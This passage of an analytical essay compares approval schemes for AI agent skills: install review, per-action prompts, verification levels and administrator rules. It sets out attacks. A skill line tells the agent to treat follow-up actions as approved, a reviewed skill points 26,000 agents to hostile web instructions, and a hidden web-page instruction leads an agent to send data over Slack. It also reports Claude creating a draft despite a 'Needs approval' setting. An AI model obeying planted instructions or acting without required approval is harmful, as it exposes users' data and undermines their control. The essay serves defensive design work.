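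With these inputs, asking about everything stops the least harm and requires the most effort from the user. The gap between 0.18 and 0.21 is too small to be meaningful because the inputs are guesses. An approval at every load would also have *a* = 1. If the user can see no more harm at load than at installation, they would have to refuse 70% of the harm they see to reach 0.21.

The model counts every harmful action equally, so a badly formatted report counts as much as the redundancy minutes. It also leaves out good actions that people refuse. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action turned down about 6% of the actions their task required. At that rate, 200 upload prompts a year would lead people to refuse about 12 harmless reports.

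### How the ranking depends on attention

Prompts for every action and prompts for sensitive steps have the same *v* in the table, so they differ only in coverage and attention. Prompting for every action stops more harm only if its *d* is above 70% of the *d* for sensitive steps. If *d* is 0.5 for sensitive steps, the break-even point is 0.35. If people still refused 60% of the visible harm after hundreds of prompts, prompting for every action would stop 0.36 of all harm, more than prompting for sensitive steps alone.

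The experiments disagree about which side of that line approvers fall on. In Anthropic's coding study, the professional testers' refusal rate fell by far more than 30% over a long session. Yan's participants, who spent only about two minutes on their prompts, did no worse with 18 prompts than with ten. A year of using `meeting-report` is closer to the testers' situation, and relying on users to stay alert through 1,000 prompts would require strong evidence.

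The same experiments give reason to doubt the *d* of 0.5 for sensitive steps. If users caught harmful uploads at the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, the share stopped would drop from 0.21 to about 0.06, well below the share a single review at installation would stop. The two would stop the same share if *d* for sensitive steps were about 0.43.

A single value of *d* also hides large differences between actions. Among Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action, 12% refused to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. People may well refuse to upload a page that names colleagues who are about to lose their jobs, even if they approve most uploads.

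### Whether two approvals add up

A user can review the skill at installation and confirm its uploads as well, for 201 prompts a year. If the two approvals catch harm independently, together they stop

1 − (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.35

The total assumes that the review and the upload prompt catch problems independently. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.21 (if the upload prompt would have caught everything the review caught) to 0.39 (if the two never catch the same problem).

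There is a case for the upper end. A review at installation is good at finding a script that steals passwords, and an upload prompt is good at catching a non-malicious skill that is about to send data it shouldn't. But some harm escapes both, such as when the contract-review skill misses renewal clauses.

The earlier approval can also weaken the later one. Someone who has read a skill and judged it safe may look less closely when later asked to let it publish. In Yan's study, participants who had decided some cases in advance by writing rules refused overreaching actions only a little over half as often as those who approved each action without writing rules. Nobody knows whether reviewing a skill has the same effect. If it lowered *d* for uploads in the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.28, the two approvals together would stop about 28% of the harm instead of 35%.

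A skill can be written to remove the later approval. One of the three skills that Wen and colleagues gave their students contains a line instructing the agent to treat follow-up actions as approved unless they are obviously unrelated to the task. A user who misses that line at installation may never see the prompts meant as a second check. Having a colleague do the install review avoids the problem of misplaced confidence, but it doesn't restore the missing prompts.

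### Changing the standard

Li and colleagues think the main weakness is in the skill format itself. They want the specification to require capability declarations, fixed versions for dependencies, and checks that a skill's contents haven't changed. Approval would apply to one version of the files, and users would grant classes of action separately. They also want a test suite to show whether each product honours the declarations. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after the standard and could adopt these changes, but its members ship competing products and would have to agree.

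In the model, these changes would mostly raise *v* at installation. A user could see that `meeting-report` publishes pages even if the description didn't mention it. Blocking undeclared actions would also stop some harm without asking anyone.

Li and colleagues themselves raise the most serious difficulty, which is that permissions that are too fine tire people out, while those that are too coarse barely restrict the skill. They suggest asking for approval again only when an update changes a skill's behaviour by more than a set amount. But that requires software that can predict an agent's behaviour from a few lines of prose, which they list among the field's unsolved problems. Adding just one sentence telling the agent to include the attendance list would have a large effect.

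A standard for skill files also cannot cover what the files point to. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a skill accepted into a community repository after review, advertised it on Instagram, and took control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's files were clean, but they sent the agent to a web page that the researchers controlled, where the harmful instructions later appeared.

### Verifying a skill to avoid later prompts

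Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, starts from the burden on the user. If the harness has to ask about every irreversible action, people will approve without reading. Metere's answer is to check the skill thoroughly beforehand and ask less afterwards. Each skill carries one of four levels:

| Level | What somebody has done | When the harness asks a person |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every irreversible action |
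| Declared | A trusted reviewer has vouched for the list of capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents that try to cause damage | As for declared skills |
| Formal | A program has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for declared skills |

An action counts as reversible if the harness can undo it by itself, for instance by holding a file change in memory until it is confirmed. An unverified `meeting-report` would need 200 prompts a year for its uploads, and perhaps 200 more for its script, since the harness can't undo everything a script might do. It would need no prompts once a reviewer had vouched for a list of actions that included running the script and publishing to the team site.

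A skill's run can pass the trials only if the changes the harness observes in a set of files match, by type of action and target, the actions its log records as approved and completed. Metere ran 27,000 simulations. A fifth had no faults, and each of the rest had one of four planted faults, such as a change outside the log or an action on the wrong file. The comparison caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This confirms that the comparison works, which its design nearly guarantees, but it is little evidence of whether a skill is wise to use.

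Metere acknowledges that the test ignores content. The lists still match if the agent writes something harmful to an approved place. This happens with the redundancy minutes. The agent publishes a page to the team site, as the reviewer expected, but the verified status has removed the prompt that would have shown the page to the user.

The model gives a rough idea of when the exchange is worthwhile. If a careful reviewer rejects every danger visible in the files, *d* at installation rises to 1 and, with *v* still at 0.3, the review stops 0.30 of the harm. An ordinary review combined with upload prompts stops 0.35, so dropping the prompts would be a mistake. But if users refuse only 13.6% of harmful uploads, that combination stops about 0.23, less than the careful review alone. Trials could also raise *v* by revealing dangers that reading doesn't. Metere's case is therefore strongest where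 people have already stopped reading their prompts. Where people still read them, a careful review combined with upload prompts would stop about 0.45.

A reviewer can also approve permissions that look safe one by one but are unsafe together. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that was allowed to read its conversation history and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The history contained an instruction that had been hidden in a web page about a software bug. When the instruction came back into the agent's context, it could direct the agent to send information to a recipient the user hadn't chosen. Metere's scheme partly addresses this because a capability list can name the permitted channels, and a message to any other channel would prompt the user for approval again.

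### Burden and control in current products

Two surveys from 2026 describe a trade-off between the effort a permission system requires and the protection or control it gives. Wang and colleagues examined 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. Of the products, 15 had runtime approval, 16 limited where the agent may work, and 14 had written policies. They argue that each of these methods either burdens the user or protects less. Limits tend to loosen over time, because every "always allow" adds a permission and few products help users take permissions back. The researchers used their own judgement to place the methods on a chart of burden against protection, and did not measure either.

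*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. The products tended either to prompt users often or to rely on review by a model that users could barely see or adjust. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission and did not let users approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. When the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, Claude still created an email draft without asking. They concluded that a model had approved it in the background. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

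The strongest evidence against Wang and colleagues is that less effort can bring more protection. They treat approval of each action as a strong guarantee because the user has to agree. But in Anthropic's coding study, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, with fewer prompts. Wang and colleagues also found no product, as of April, that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intention, but by August Claude Code did this by default. They are still right that a better model can't supply facts nobody has told it, and in June only the user knows that three colleagues haven't heard the news.

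Michael and Roesner's finding is about control, so better classifiers don't refute it. But five agents from two companies are weak evidence that the choice is forced. Codex had a visible switch for model review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session. Claude Code, which wasn't among the five, lets a user require a prompt for uploads and leave the rest to the classifier. Doing so takes one line in a settings file, though most people using an office skill will probably never write it.

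### Rules set by an organisation

An employer can write that line for them. Anthropic's *managed settings* describes a file that administrators place on every machine and that individual users can't override. The file can switch off the mode that bypasses permission checks and make Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules. Administrators can give different groups different rules. GitHub (2026) has a similar control for Copilot, in preview since June, that lets a company limit plugins to marketplaces it lists. This control presumably doesn't cover a skill that someone copies onto their machine by hand.

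Suppose 20 people use `meeting-report`. If each of them reviews it at install and confirms every upload, they make 4,020 decisions a year between them. If an administrator does the install review for everyone, the total falls to 4,001. The administrator's review is probably better, because the administrator knows what to look for, but the 4,000 upload prompts remain. A rule allowing uploads to the team site would remove those, including the one in June.

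Central rules therefore work best for questions that have the same answer for everybody. Nobody in the office should publish minutes on a public website, so a rule can forbid it without prompting anyone. Whether a set of minutes should go on the team site depends on the meeting, which the administrator didn't attend, so the sensible rule is to have the harness prompt the user.

An administrator's mistake also affects everyone at once. A list of trusted marketplaces would not have protected against Air Security's skill if the repository that accepted it had been on the list. The administrator's rules also may not work the same way everywhere. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read a rules file on the user's machine, so the administrator has to deliver the rules another way. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office tasks, allowing only the administrator's permission rules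 removes the advance permission to write to the user's chosen folders. In sessions that ask before edits, Cowork can't show the prompt that should replace that permission.

### Matching the approval to the skill

About three in ten of the listings that Pandey and colleagues examined had none of the capabilities they class as elevated, such as running commands or sending data. For a skill that is only reference text, reading it once at installation and again when it changes is enough. The skill takes no action of its own that a user could confirm, so *a* for step confirmation is close to zero. Because the reading is the only check, it should be done with some care. Somebody who knows contracts should read the contract-review skill, since a security scanner would find nothing in it to flag.

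Skills that change local files need a review and a reliable way to undo. If the harness can restore yesterday's version, asking the user before each of 200 file writes a year gains little. Deletions, writes outside the working folder and edits to the agent's own instructions are worth a prompt, because the user may not be able to reverse them or may not notice them. Another skill that Wen and colleagues used saves homework reminders in its own SKILL.md, where the agent will read them as instructions in later sessions. Their students could answer "approve", "require changes" or "reject", and the right change here is small, since the skill only needs to save the reminders in a separate file. Most install prompts don't let the user require changes. Undo also helps only after someone notices the error, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months.

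For skills that make payments or that publish, send or delete things elsewhere, the user should review the files and also confirm the final action after the agent has filled in the details. Pan and colleagues keep their `confirm` setting for operations like these. Verification can justify dropping other prompts, such as the one for a script that a reviewer has read and pinned to a hash, but it is a poor reason to drop the prompt for an upload whose contents change every time.

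`meeting-report` belongs to all three groups because it includes reference text (the style guide), writes a local file (the report), and makes an upload that can't be undone. Treating the whole skill as dangerous would mean 1,000 prompts, but if it were treated as harmless, the agent would put the redundancy minutes online. It makes more sense to set approval by step than by skill, with one review of the folder, no prompts for reading and writing, and a prompt before each upload.
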